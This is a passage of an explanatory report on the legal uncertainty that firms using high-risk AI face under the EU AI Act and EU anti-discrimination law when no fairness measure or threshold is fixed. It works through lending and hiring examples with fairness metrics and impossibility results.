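# Legal uncertainty for firms using high-risk AI when the law fixes no definition of fairness

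## What does the law ask of firms that use high-risk AI systems?

The EU AI Act binds firms and public bodies across the European Union and sets stricter duties for AI systems that could do more harm. It bans a few uses of AI. The next tier is high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Firms that make these systems must look for bias and reduce it. Older laws against discrimination also apply to these systems. Neither the Act nor the older laws specify which measure of fairness a firm should use or how large a gap between groups it may leave.

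Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system scores applicants on their income, debts and repayment history, and the bank lends to everyone above a cut-off. In the first year, the bank approves 60% of the men who apply and 50% of the women. A rejected woman complains, and the bank must show that the system does not discriminate. The bank knows its approval rates, but not whether a ten-point gap is lawful or what evidence would justify it.

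### When a system counts as high-risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They did so partly because the technical standards meant to accompany the Act were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated.

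The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives two reasons an AI system can be high-risk. It may serve as a safety component in a product, such as a lift or a toy, that already needs an outside check under EU law. Or its maker may intend it for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or insurance pricing. Annex III classifies systems by their use, so a simple statistical model and a large neural network can carry the same duties if both score borrowers. The Commission estimated in 2021 that between 5% and 15% of all AI systems would be high-risk, but this figure has drawn criticism (Meding, *It's complicated*, 2025).

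The bank's system falls under point 5(b) of the annex. *Essential Services Spotlight*, from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that this point covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons and leaves out fraud detection. According to William Fry, another Irish firm, a system that establishes credit scores stays high-risk whatever else it does, so adding a fraud check to a scoring tool does not take it off the list. Banks must meet these duties on top of strict sector rules for their models, and DLA Piper (2026) describes combining the two as a key challenge for the sector.

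Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter has already fixed the tasks and qualifications and the software only puts them into prose, it performs a narrow procedural task and is not classed as high-risk. If the software itself works out what qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, since its choices affect who can get the job. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which in EU data protection law means evaluating personal aspects of someone, including their economic situation, by automated means. Credit scoring does this, so the bank cannot rely on the exception. These guidelines are not binding,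 and the Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

### Who carries the duties

The Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the amendments marked, gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

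A firm can be both provider and deployer, because the roles depend on what it does. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds its scoring model in-house is both. A bank that buys a model and then substantially modifies it also becomes its provider. The original supplier must then help the new provider, and under the 2026 amendment it must hand over the technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

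Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must run a risk management process, examine its data for bias and act on what it finds, document its tests, and give deployers the information they need to use the system properly. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. Some deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Meding says this last duty applies only to public bodies, but Article 27 of the Act also names deployers of credit-scoring systems, so it applies to the bank.

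This division can make bias harder to test for, because a provider may not know exactly where and on whom its customers will use the system. Meding warns that fairness tests by the provider alone may therefore be incomplete or wrong for the setting. The software company may have tested its model on borrowers from a whole country, while the bank lends mostly to young people in one city. The gap between men and women may differ between these two populations.

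Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. For some other systems, an outside organisation called a notified body does it. In line with this, a new annex in the amended Act lists the kinds of system for which a notified body can seek designation, and the only areas of use on the list are regulated products and biometric systems such as facial recognition. The software company will therefore declare its own scoring system compliant, and no authority will have approved the bias tests in advance. Meding considers it an open question whether self-assessment is enough to protect people's rights.

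If an authority later disagrees with a firm's view that it has met its duties, the firm can be fined. Under Article 99, reproduced with the 2026 changes in *Chapter XII* on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, the maximum fine for a provider or deployer that breaches its duties is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the smaller category, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. Member states write the detailed penalty rules, which may include warnings, and penalties must be proportionate. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December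 2027.

### The older law on discrimination

EU anti-discrimination law is much older than the AI Act and applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It consists mainly of directives, which each member state carries out through its own legislation. One directive forbids discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, both at work and in access to goods and services. Another covers sex in access to goods and services, and a third covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Such traits are called protected characteristics. The directives on ethnic origin and sex matter most for the bank, although separate rules also forbid discrimination in consumer credit.

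Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Meding points out that the claimant need not prove intent. If the bank's system took points off because an applicant was a woman, that would be direct discrimination. A sound business reason would not normally justify it, because the law allows only narrow exceptions.

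Most scoring systems use neutral data that correlate strongly with protected characteristics, rather than the characteristics themselves, according to *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student paper for a Stanford and Vienna working paper series. The bank's system might mark applicants down for part-time work. The rule is the same for everybody, but more women than men work part-time, so women lose out on more loans. This may be indirect discrimination, which is a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

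The bank can defend itself by showing objective justification, which means that it has a legitimate aim and pursues it by appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding loans that borrowers will not repay is clearly a legitimate aim. Marking down part-time work is appropriate only if it helps to predict default, which the bank can test on its own records. Necessity is harder to show. If another version of the model predicted default equally well and left a gap of four points instead of ten, the bank would struggle to explain why it needed the first version. If the other version predicted slightly worse, the answer would depend on how much accuracy a court expects a lender to give up, and the directives set no figure for that. Under the directives, once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove that there was none.

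US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment, the counterpart of direct discrimination, generally requires intent. Disparate impact resembles indirect discrimination. An employer can defend against a disparate impact claim by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The AI Act and the equality directives overlap only in part. According to Meding, the Act deals mainly with the data that go into a high-risk system, while the system's decisions remain largely a matter for the older law. Deman similarly concludes that the Act regulates bias as a technical fault, while the equality directives still decide what counts as discrimination. The software company could therefore meet every requirement of the Act and the bank could still lose its case against the rejected applicant. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation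 that firms keep under the AI Act when they need it for their work, so a supplier's own bias tests may be used as evidence in a discrimination dispute.

### Bias, discrimination and fairness

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing, and much of the confusion about a firm's duties starts there.

Bias here means a statistical property, such as the ten-point gap in approval rates or a set of training data in which women hardly appear. An engineer can measure either without judging whether it is wrong. The AI Act does not define bias, and the definition the Commission used in 2021, "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes", includes a moral judgement.

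A court or authority determines whether a firm has discriminated by deciding which groups to compare, whether the disadvantage is serious enough and whether the firm has justified it. A measurable gap between groups may turn out to be lawful, and a bank that approves men and women at identical rates still discriminates if it rejects a woman because of her sex.

Fairness is a moral judgement about how a system ought to treat people. Meding notes that it is not a specific legal term and that non-discrimination is arguably its closest relative in law. Computer scientists quantify it with several different fairness measures. Demographic parity means equal approval rates across groups, which the bank's system does not produce. Predictive parity means that predictions are right equally often in every group, and the same system could satisfy it if the women it approves repay as reliably as the men.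 To check for equal error rates, the bank would have to compare the mistakes its system makes about each group. The same system can therefore pass one measure and fail another on the same data.

### Fixed rules and open norms

Banks are used to fixed rules, where a firm can learn in advance what the law requires. For example, EU law requires a bank to hold core capital worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The calculation is complicated, but the threshold is public, so a bank at 4.4% knows that it falls short before a supervisor tells it.

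The AI Act requires "appropriate" measures against bias, and the equality directives require "appropriate and necessary" means. Such general wording creates open norms, and authorities and courts decide case by case what these duties require. Lawmakers often choose open norms so that the law can cover situations nobody foresaw.

The result is legal uncertainty, which here means that a firm cannot predict whether an authority or a court will judge its conduct lawful. The bank could commission every available test, learn precisely how its system treats each group and still be unsure, because it does not know what standard it will be judged by. Legal uncertainty also differs from the risk of being caught. A firm that knowingly breaks a clear rule and hopes that nobody notices faces that risk, but it knows what the law is.

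The bank and its supplier have a binding duty and can be fined for breaching it, but what fulfils the duty depends on the context. A gap in outcomes between groups that a lender can justify by differences in repayment may be indefensible in software that screens job applicants, and a correction that suits one bank's customers may be wrong for another's. Firms have to choose an approach before any authority has told them which approaches are good enough.

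## Why does no single measure of fairness suit every use?

If the outcome that a system predicts is more frequent in one group than in another, a system that satisfies one of the most common fairness measures will usually fail at least one of the others. A firm therefore has to decide which measure matters most. A measure that suits a lender can be a poor choice for an employer or a hospital, and the EU's courts have never set a general limit on how far two groups' results may differ.

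### Three measures applied to one lender

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A 200 applicants would default, and in group B 400 would. The share of a group that has the predicted outcome is its base rate, so the base rate of default is 20% in A and 40% in B. The lender's system flags the applicants it expects to default, and the lender refuses them. Statisticians call such a flag a "positive", although it is bad news for the applicant. In each group the system catches 75% of the defaulters, and 60% of the people it flags really would have defaulted. Those figures fix all the others:

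| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted (true positives, TP) | 150 | 300 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false positives, FP) | 100 | 200 |
| Approved, will default (false negatives, FN) | 50 | 100 |
| Approved, will repay (true negatives, TN) | 700 | 400 |

Each fairness measure compares a different ratio of these counts across the two groups.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
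|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: equal refusal rates | (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants | 25% | 50% |
| Equal error rates: equal false positive rates (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Equal error rates: equal false negative rates (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | 25% | 25% |
| Predictive parity: equal positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |

The system satisfies predictive parity and misses the same share of defaulters in both groups. But it refuses twice as many people in B as in A, including a third of B's creditworthy applicants and only an eighth of A's. The lender can truthfully claim that a refusal means the same thing in both groups, a 60% chance of default, but a creditworthy applicant from B can truthfully reply that she would have been much less likely to be wrongly refused in group A.

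Even predictive parity depends on which decision the lender examines. About 7% of the people it approves in group A will default, compared with 20% in group B. If the lender tested its approvals instead of its refusals, it would have to report that its predictions are less reliable for group B.

### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) works out how these ratios depend on each other. The paper is about the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but its reasoning applies to any yes-or-no prediction.

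Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN defaulters, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives (1 − FNR) × pN correct refusals. For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 60% this is 0.4/0.6, or two wrong refusals for every three correct ones. Dividing the wrong refusals by the (1 − p)N people who would have repaid gives the false positive rate:

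FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this comes to 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 12.5%, and for group B to 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 33.3%. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), which depends on the share of each group that would default. So if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ unless the system makes no wrong refusals.

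The lender can decide which equality to give up. To cut wrong refusals in B to 12.5% while keeping 60% of its refusals there correct, it would have to catch only 28% of B's defaulters instead of 75%. To keep catching 75%, it would need 80% of its refusals in B to be correct, against 60% in A. This would require a more accurate model for group B, and a refusal would then be stronger evidence of default in B than in A. Chouldechova suggests that giving up predictive parity may be better in some cases, because the alternatives can help one part of a group and hurt another.

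Even a lender that could foresee every default would fail demographic parity, because it would refuse 200 people in A and 400 in B. If it refused 250 in each group, it would lend to at least 150 people in B who would default. If it refused 500 in each, it would turn away at least 300 creditworthy people in A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

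- Calibration within groups: of the people who receive a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof, which can be applied to the lender's figures, and proposes a way of weighing the conditions against each other. Let x be the average score of people who will repay and y the average score of people who will default. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its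 number of defaulters. That gives 800x + 200y = 200 for group A and 600x + 400y = 400 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter must receive a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero. If both groups contained 200 defaulters, the two equations would be identical, and the lender could meet all three conditions by giving everybody a score of 20%, although that score would not help it decide who gets a loan.

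The theorem holds whether software or a loan officer assigns the scores. Kleinberg and his co-authors make no recommendation about which condition to drop.

### How the use affects the choice

In lending, a wrong refusal harms the applicant and a missed default costs the lender money, although a borrower who takes on a debt she cannot repay suffers too. This is a reason to look at false positive rates, since a lender already has a commercial motive to keep missed defaults low. But a lender cannot observe these rates, because the people it refuses never get the chance to repay. In the example, it would see only the 50 defaults among 750 loans in A and the 100 among 500 in B. It would have to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid, perhaps from other lenders' records.

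Hiring differs from lending because jobs are scarce. An employer with ten vacancies can't correct a wrong rejection without rejecting someone else, whereas a bank can often make one more loan. Employers also have no outcome as clear as default on a loan. They see how well people work only after hiring them, and often through the ratings of managers who may be biased. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it requires no data on outcomes. Chouldechova thinks it well suited to employment and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. However, it takes no account of qualifications, so an employer could meet it by choosing carefully among men and at random among women.

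In medicine, equal rates of positive predictions would be a mistake if the groups differ in how often they fall ill. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that clinicians would not want equal rates, and consider error rates and predictive reliability more relevant. Suppose a disease affects 60 in 1,000 men and 20 in 1,000 women. If a triage system flags 40 in 1,000 of each, it will miss at least 20 sick men and wrongly flag at least 20 healthy women. Here a flag brings help, so the patients it misses suffer most, and a hospital has good reason to compare false negative rates. The lender's score would raise the same concern if the lender used it to offer debt advice rather than refuse loans.

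In fraud control, as in lending, a wrong flag hurts an innocent person, who may face an investigation or lose a payment while it lasts. Records are a bigger problem in fraud control, however. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 benefit claimants, of whom 50 cheat. If inspectors check 200 people at random in group A and 400 in group B, they will find about 10 cheats in A and 20 in B. A system that learns from these records and treats everyone who was not caught as honest will rate group B as twice as risky. It could still pass a test of predictive parity on the same records, because they contain the error that the test should detect.

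Chouldechova warns that crime data count some people who reoffended as law-abiding, because US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year she cites. If the police catch members of one group more readily, tests of error rates and predictive parity may both mislead. Equal error rates are much more attractive when a firm can trust its records of outcomes than when those records reflect past discrimination.

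Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, recommend that firms and regulators match measures to the social setting instead of looking for one that fits all. Competent people could still disagree about a single use. In lending, for example, they could differ on how to weigh wrongly refusing a loan against lending to someone who defaults.

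### What the courts have left open

The equality directives set no numerical threshold for the "particular disadvantage" that indirect discrimination requires, and the EU's judges have not set one either. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the lack of a clear black-and-white rule as one of the law's weaknesses.

The leading case, *Seymour-Smith*, concerned a British rule that let workers complain of unfair dismissal only after two years with their employer. Two women who had lost their jobs sooner argued that the rule hurt women more than men, and the figures showed that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet it. The Court of Justice (1999) said the "best approach" was to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet a rule with the same proportions for women. It left the national court to judge whether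 the statistics were relevant and valid, how large the disparity was and how long it had lasted.

According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020), the Court of Justice regarded the 8.5-point difference as too small to show discrimination. But when the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found by three votes to two that the rule had a considerable disparate impact on women, although it accepted the government's justification. These rulings would give little guidance to the bank with the ten-point gap between men and women, since its gap is only slightly larger than the one on which senior judges disagreed.

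Later cases have not produced a threshold. The phrases that Wachter and colleagues collected from the judgments include "considerably more" and "far greater number". Figures appear occasionally. The Court found sufficient evidence of a disadvantage where women made up 80% or 87% of the people affected by a rule, and an Advocate General advising the Court thought that 60% would probably be too little. In a 2019 case about Spanish pensions for part-time workers, 75% of whom were women, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) again left the national court to decide whether the statistics were "valid, representative and significant", as Courthouse News reported.

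Judges also have to decide whom to compare. The Court rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany, but it considered figures for Bavaria alone when the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. In a Danish case about car loans, the lender asked for extra proof of identity from people born outside the Nordic countries, the EU and a few other states. The Court refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

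The form of the comparison can also change the answer. Wachter and colleagues found two tests behind the judgments. Demographic disparity exists if a group's share of the losers exceeds its share of the winners. What they call negative dominance exists only if the group makes up more than half of the losers and less than half of the winners. The tests give the same result when the groups are the same size, as men and women roughly are, but can differ for minorities. If the lender in the example had only 100 applicants from group B and kept its refusal rates, it would refuse 250 people from A and 50 from B. Members of B would still be twice as likely to be refused, but they would make up only a sixth of the people refused, so a court using negative dominance would see no problem. Wachter and colleagues urge courts to abandon that test for this reason.

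Choosing a measure and a limit would still leave some difficulties. Deck and colleagues imagine a rule that employers must hire men and women at equal rates, with a standard statistical test to detect breaches. With 1,800 male and 200 female applicants, the test's chance of missing a breach differs by six percentage points between accepting 780 people and accepting 980, even though the gap between men's and women's hiring rates is the same.

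### Flexible by design

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that this openness is deliberate. Lawmakers wrote the directives in general terms so that each member state could fit them to its own circumstances, and the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, whether it falls on a minority, and the group's history in that country. Wachter and her colleagues call the judges' freedom "both intentional and advantageous". In their view, a software developer who sets the acceptable gap in code takes over a political decision without democratic authority.

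They concede that this openness has drawbacks. National courts apply contradictory tests, and firms can pick the measure that makes them look best, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The lender in the example could publish its two 60% figures without mentioning the creditworthy people it refuses. Another weakness is that someone rejected by a scoring system usually sees no rule, so a pattern in the numbers may be the only sign that anything is wrong. Judges could do without statistics when most disputed rules were plainly visible, such as a ban on beards that would exclude Sikh men.

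*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* proposes standardising the evidence and leaving the verdict to the courts. Its proposed statistic, conditional demographic disparity, compares people who are alike in some relevant respect. Among those people, a disparity exists if the protected group makes up a larger share of those who get the unfavourable outcome than of those who get the favourable one.

Suppose that the lender sorts its applicants by whether they have a clean repayment record:

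| Repayment record | Refused in group A | Refused in group B | B's share of the refused (D) | B's share of the approved (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 of 800 | 50 of 400 | 33% | 33% |
| Blemished | 150 of 200 | 450 of 600 | 75% | 75% |
| All applicants | 250 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 67% | 40% |

Group B makes up 67% of refused applicants and 40% of approved ones. This disparity disappears among applicants with the same type of record. In each group, the lender refuses 12.5% of people with clean records and 75% of people with blemished ones.

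Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the method on a well-known study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the part of the data covering six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected, which looks like bias against women. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The method computes the shares for each department and averages them, giving more weight to departments with more applicants. In these averages, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

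The result depends heavily on the choice of R. Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on a factor closely tied to the protected characteristic can hide a disparity, and they liken the choice to the legal question of objective justification. If group B has more blemished records because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, the table above conceals the disadvantage that a court should examine. The statistic also does not measure who would have repaid. Wachter and colleagues accept that it cannot show whether a disparity is lawful and want courts to decide which factors count. A bank that adopts the statistic can present its figures in a way that many people understand, but it still has to guess which factors a judge will accept.

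### How serious is the conflict in practice?

Some computer scientists believe that people have drawn overly pessimistic conclusions from the impossibility results, which concern exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allows small gaps instead, and counts the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are mathematically possible at different base rates. With a tolerance of five percentage points on each measure, it finds many combinations that satisfy equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity together, as long as the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 points.

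The lender's base rates differ by 20 points, and its system, with a gap of almost 21 points in wrong refusals, is far outside the tolerance. The lender could meet the tolerance in two ways. The first is to keep the share of refusals that are correct near its present level, at 60% in A and 65% in B, and catch only about 35% of the defaulters in A and 30% in B. It would then stop 190 of the 600 defaulters, down from 450. The second is to use a better model. If 77% of its refusals in A and 82% in B were correct, it could catch 75% and 70% of the defaulters and keep the gap in wrong refusals just under five points. The lender can therefore meet the tolerance, but only by making more bad loans or finding a much better way of predicting default.

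Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that would meet all three measures without making the predictions less precise. In Taiwanese loan data, where 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men defaulted, such a selection existed however many people the lender picked. For one Ukrainian school exam no selection worked, although the base rates were only 6.4 points apart (4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys). Rare outcomes make the conflict harder to avoid, which matters for predicting fraud. The search used recorded outcomes to choose people, but a real lender has to decide before it knows who will default. The experiment therefore shows that a fair selection exists in many datasets, without showing whether a firm could find one.

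In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjust a finished model's output to come as close as possible to satisfying demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity at once. They report gains on all three with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) likewise concludes that the impossibility theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs.

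This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that their conditions can be approximately satisfied only if base rates are approximately equal or predictions are approximately perfect. The theorem leaves a good deal of room to satisfy the conditions at a tolerance of five points, but very little at half a point. The conflict may be too small to worry a lender when groups have similar base rates, as in the Taiwanese data, but it remains serious when base rates differ widely or the outcome is rare.

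Bell and colleagues consider a gap of five points reasonable in many settings, but no EU court has endorsed that figure or any other. Even a small gap may count against a firm, because the Court of Justice accepted in *Seymour-Smith* that a lesser disparity can be evidence of discrimination if it stays fairly constant over a long period.

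## What does the EU AI Act leave the firm to decide?

The AI Act requires a firm to look for bias, reduce it and keep records of both, but leaves the firm to decide what counts as bias and how much may remain. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. They doubt that technical standards will answer all the difficult questions.

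For example, a software company might sell a supermarket chain a system for scoring job applications, which the chain uses to draw up shortlists for store managers. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. In one round, 600 men and 400 women apply, and the system shortlists 120 of the men (20%) and 60 of the women (15%).

### What each provision requires

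Article 9 obliges the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right under the EU's Charter, so the provider has to treat discrimination as a risk of its product. The Commission's first draft of this article did not mention fundamental rights. According to Meding, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added them in 2022.

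The provider must then reduce these risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and the risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges or by what criterion. The software company assesses its own system, so it will make the first judgement. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Deman notes that the Act neither explains these terms nor gives guidance on them. Because the company must set its metrics and thresholds in advance, it cannot pick the most flattering measure after testing, but it can still start with a lenient one.

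Article 9 also has gaps. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and Deman reports that, on a literal reading, the provider need not identify other risks. The provider must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the duty to act refers only to risks from the intended use, which may be a drafting mistake. If managers predictably used the shortlisting software to choose whom to make redundant, the software company would have to evaluate that risk but might not have to act on it.

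Article 10 contains the Act's main rule on bias. Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for "possible biases" that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. The Act does not define "bias", and Deman observes that psychologists and statisticians use the word for different things that call for different remedies. It is also unclear how probable the harm must be before a bias is "likely" to cause it. A provider looking for biases that lead to unlawful discrimination has to predict what a court would find unlawful, and the case law sets no threshold. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites researchers who regard two questions as pressing: which biases lead to discriminatory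 models, and what evidence shows that a firm has made enough effort.

Article 15(4) applies to systems that continue to learn after release. Suppose recruiters open the highest-ranked applications first, most of these come from men, and the system treats being opened as a sign of quality. It will rank similar applications higher next time. The provider must eliminate the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it "as far as possible", but the article does not specify how far that is. A provider that freezes its model before selling it appears to fall outside this rule. If it later trains a new version on the recruiters' choices, Article 10 applies to that data.

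Annex IV requires the provider to document, among other things, the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", the system's accuracy for specific groups, any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, and why its performance metrics are appropriate. The provider must keep this file for ten years. The annex sets no minimum result, so a file that accurately records the five-point gap between men and women satisfies the annex, even if an authority later decides that the gap breaches Article 9.

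Article 27 requires some deployers to make a fundamental rights assessment before first use. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, these are public bodies, private entities that provide public services, credit scorers, and firms that use AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The supermarket chain is none of these, so it does not need this assessment for its hiring software, but a city council that bought the same product would.

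The council would have to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and what it will do if harm occurs. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the council to measure anything or wait for approval, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment the provider has already made.

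### The choices that remain

The software company could comply with all of this in many ways. The table lists seven choices the Act leaves open and, for each, two answers that a careful firm might defend.

| Choice | The Act's wording | Possible answers for the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups? | "Persons or groups of persons" on whom the system will be used | Men and women, or also age, disability and ethnic origin, separately and combined |
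| Which harm? | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, or prohibited discrimination | Qualified people miss the shortlist, or some people never see the job advertisement |
| Which fairness measure? | "Prior defined metrics" | Equal shortlisting rates, or equal shares of qualified applicants missed |
| How large a gap? | An "acceptable" residual risk | Five points, or the smallest gap the firm can reach without losing accuracy |
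| Which data? | "Relevant" and "sufficiently representative" | Past applicants, or everyone who could do the job |
| Which correction? | "Appropriate measures" | Rebalance the training data, or stop counting career breaks |
| When to test again? | "Regular systematic review" | Every year, or whenever the mix of applicants changes |

Choosing which groups to compare is difficult. If the software company combines two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and disability status, it has 60 groups to compare, and 1,000 applicants leave fewer than 17 in each on average. Grazioso and colleagues warn that many such groups are too small for reliable estimates. But a system can treat women as a whole and older people as a whole fairly and still treat older women badly. According to Meding, it is an open question whether the Court of Justice recognises discrimination that arises only from such a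 combination. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that New York City requires yearly audits of hiring software by race, ethnicity and sex, including combinations such as Black women.

The gap a firm should tolerate also depends on group size. Suppose that 40 of the 400 women are over 55 and the system shortlists three of them, or 7.5%, half the rate for all women. If each had a 15% chance, a result this low or lower would occur about one time in eight. In a national campaign with 20,000 male and 20,000 female applicants, shortlisting rates of 20% and 18% would almost certainly not be due to chance, and about 400 fewer women would be shortlisted than at equal rates. A firm that tolerated gaps of up to five points would investigate the first case and ignore the second. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that standard metrics often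 flag gaps that may be due to chance and miss real ones. The paper proposes tests that adapt to group size and identify groups for which the data are insufficient to show a disparity. The Act does not require any such test.

Like the lender's system, the hiring system can pass one fairness measure and fail another. Suppose experienced recruiters read all 1,000 applications and consider 150 men and 75 women qualified, and the shortlist contains 90 of these men and 45 of these women. The system misses 40% of the qualified people of each sex, and 75% of the shortlisted men and 75% of the shortlisted women are qualified. It fails demographic parity but passes predictive parity and the comparison of missed candidates. The software company could report either result and describe the metric it used as appropriate to the purpose.

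Suppose the firm could cut the gap in shortlisting rates to two points, but only 70% of the people on the shortlist would then be qualified. Article 9 calls for "an appropriate balance" between the Act's requirements, and Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act does not specify how much accuracy a firm should give up to narrow the gap.

The training data raise a similar problem because they could represent either the applicants, 40% of whom are women, or the shop assistants the chain would like to promote, of whom perhaps 60% are women. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but a manager's unfairly low rating of an employee does not look like an error in a database.

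Firms can correct bias in the training data, during training or in the finished system's scores. Deleting a job applicant's sex from the data is rarely enough, because the system can infer it from other information, such as career breaks. Kgomosotho (*Analysing the EU AI Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2025) calls this the proxy problem and thinks the Act gives it too little attention. Firms must also check that their correction is lawful, since some methods treat individuals differently because of their sex.

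The Act sets no interval for repeating the tests. Article 17 requires the provider to specify the frequency in its own quality management system. The software company could schedule tests every three years and follow that schedule, even if the mix of people applying for the chain's jobs changes within months.

### Data or decisions?

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the bias duties concern only the data that go into a system or also the decisions it produces. Suppose the software company's training data contain equal numbers of men and women, with accurate and complete records. The model still learns to mark down applicants for career breaks, which more women have taken, and so shortlists fewer women.

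Meding reads the duties narrowly. The examination under Article 10(2)(f) covers training, validation and testing data, and Article 15(4) covers outputs only if a system keeps learning. On this reading, computer scientists' fairness measures for outputs do not apply directly, and technical standards cannot simply add a duty to test outputs. Recital 67, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, supports him. The extract from it in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) calls for attention to biases "in the data sets". The software company could then argue that it had met Article 10 because its data were sound.

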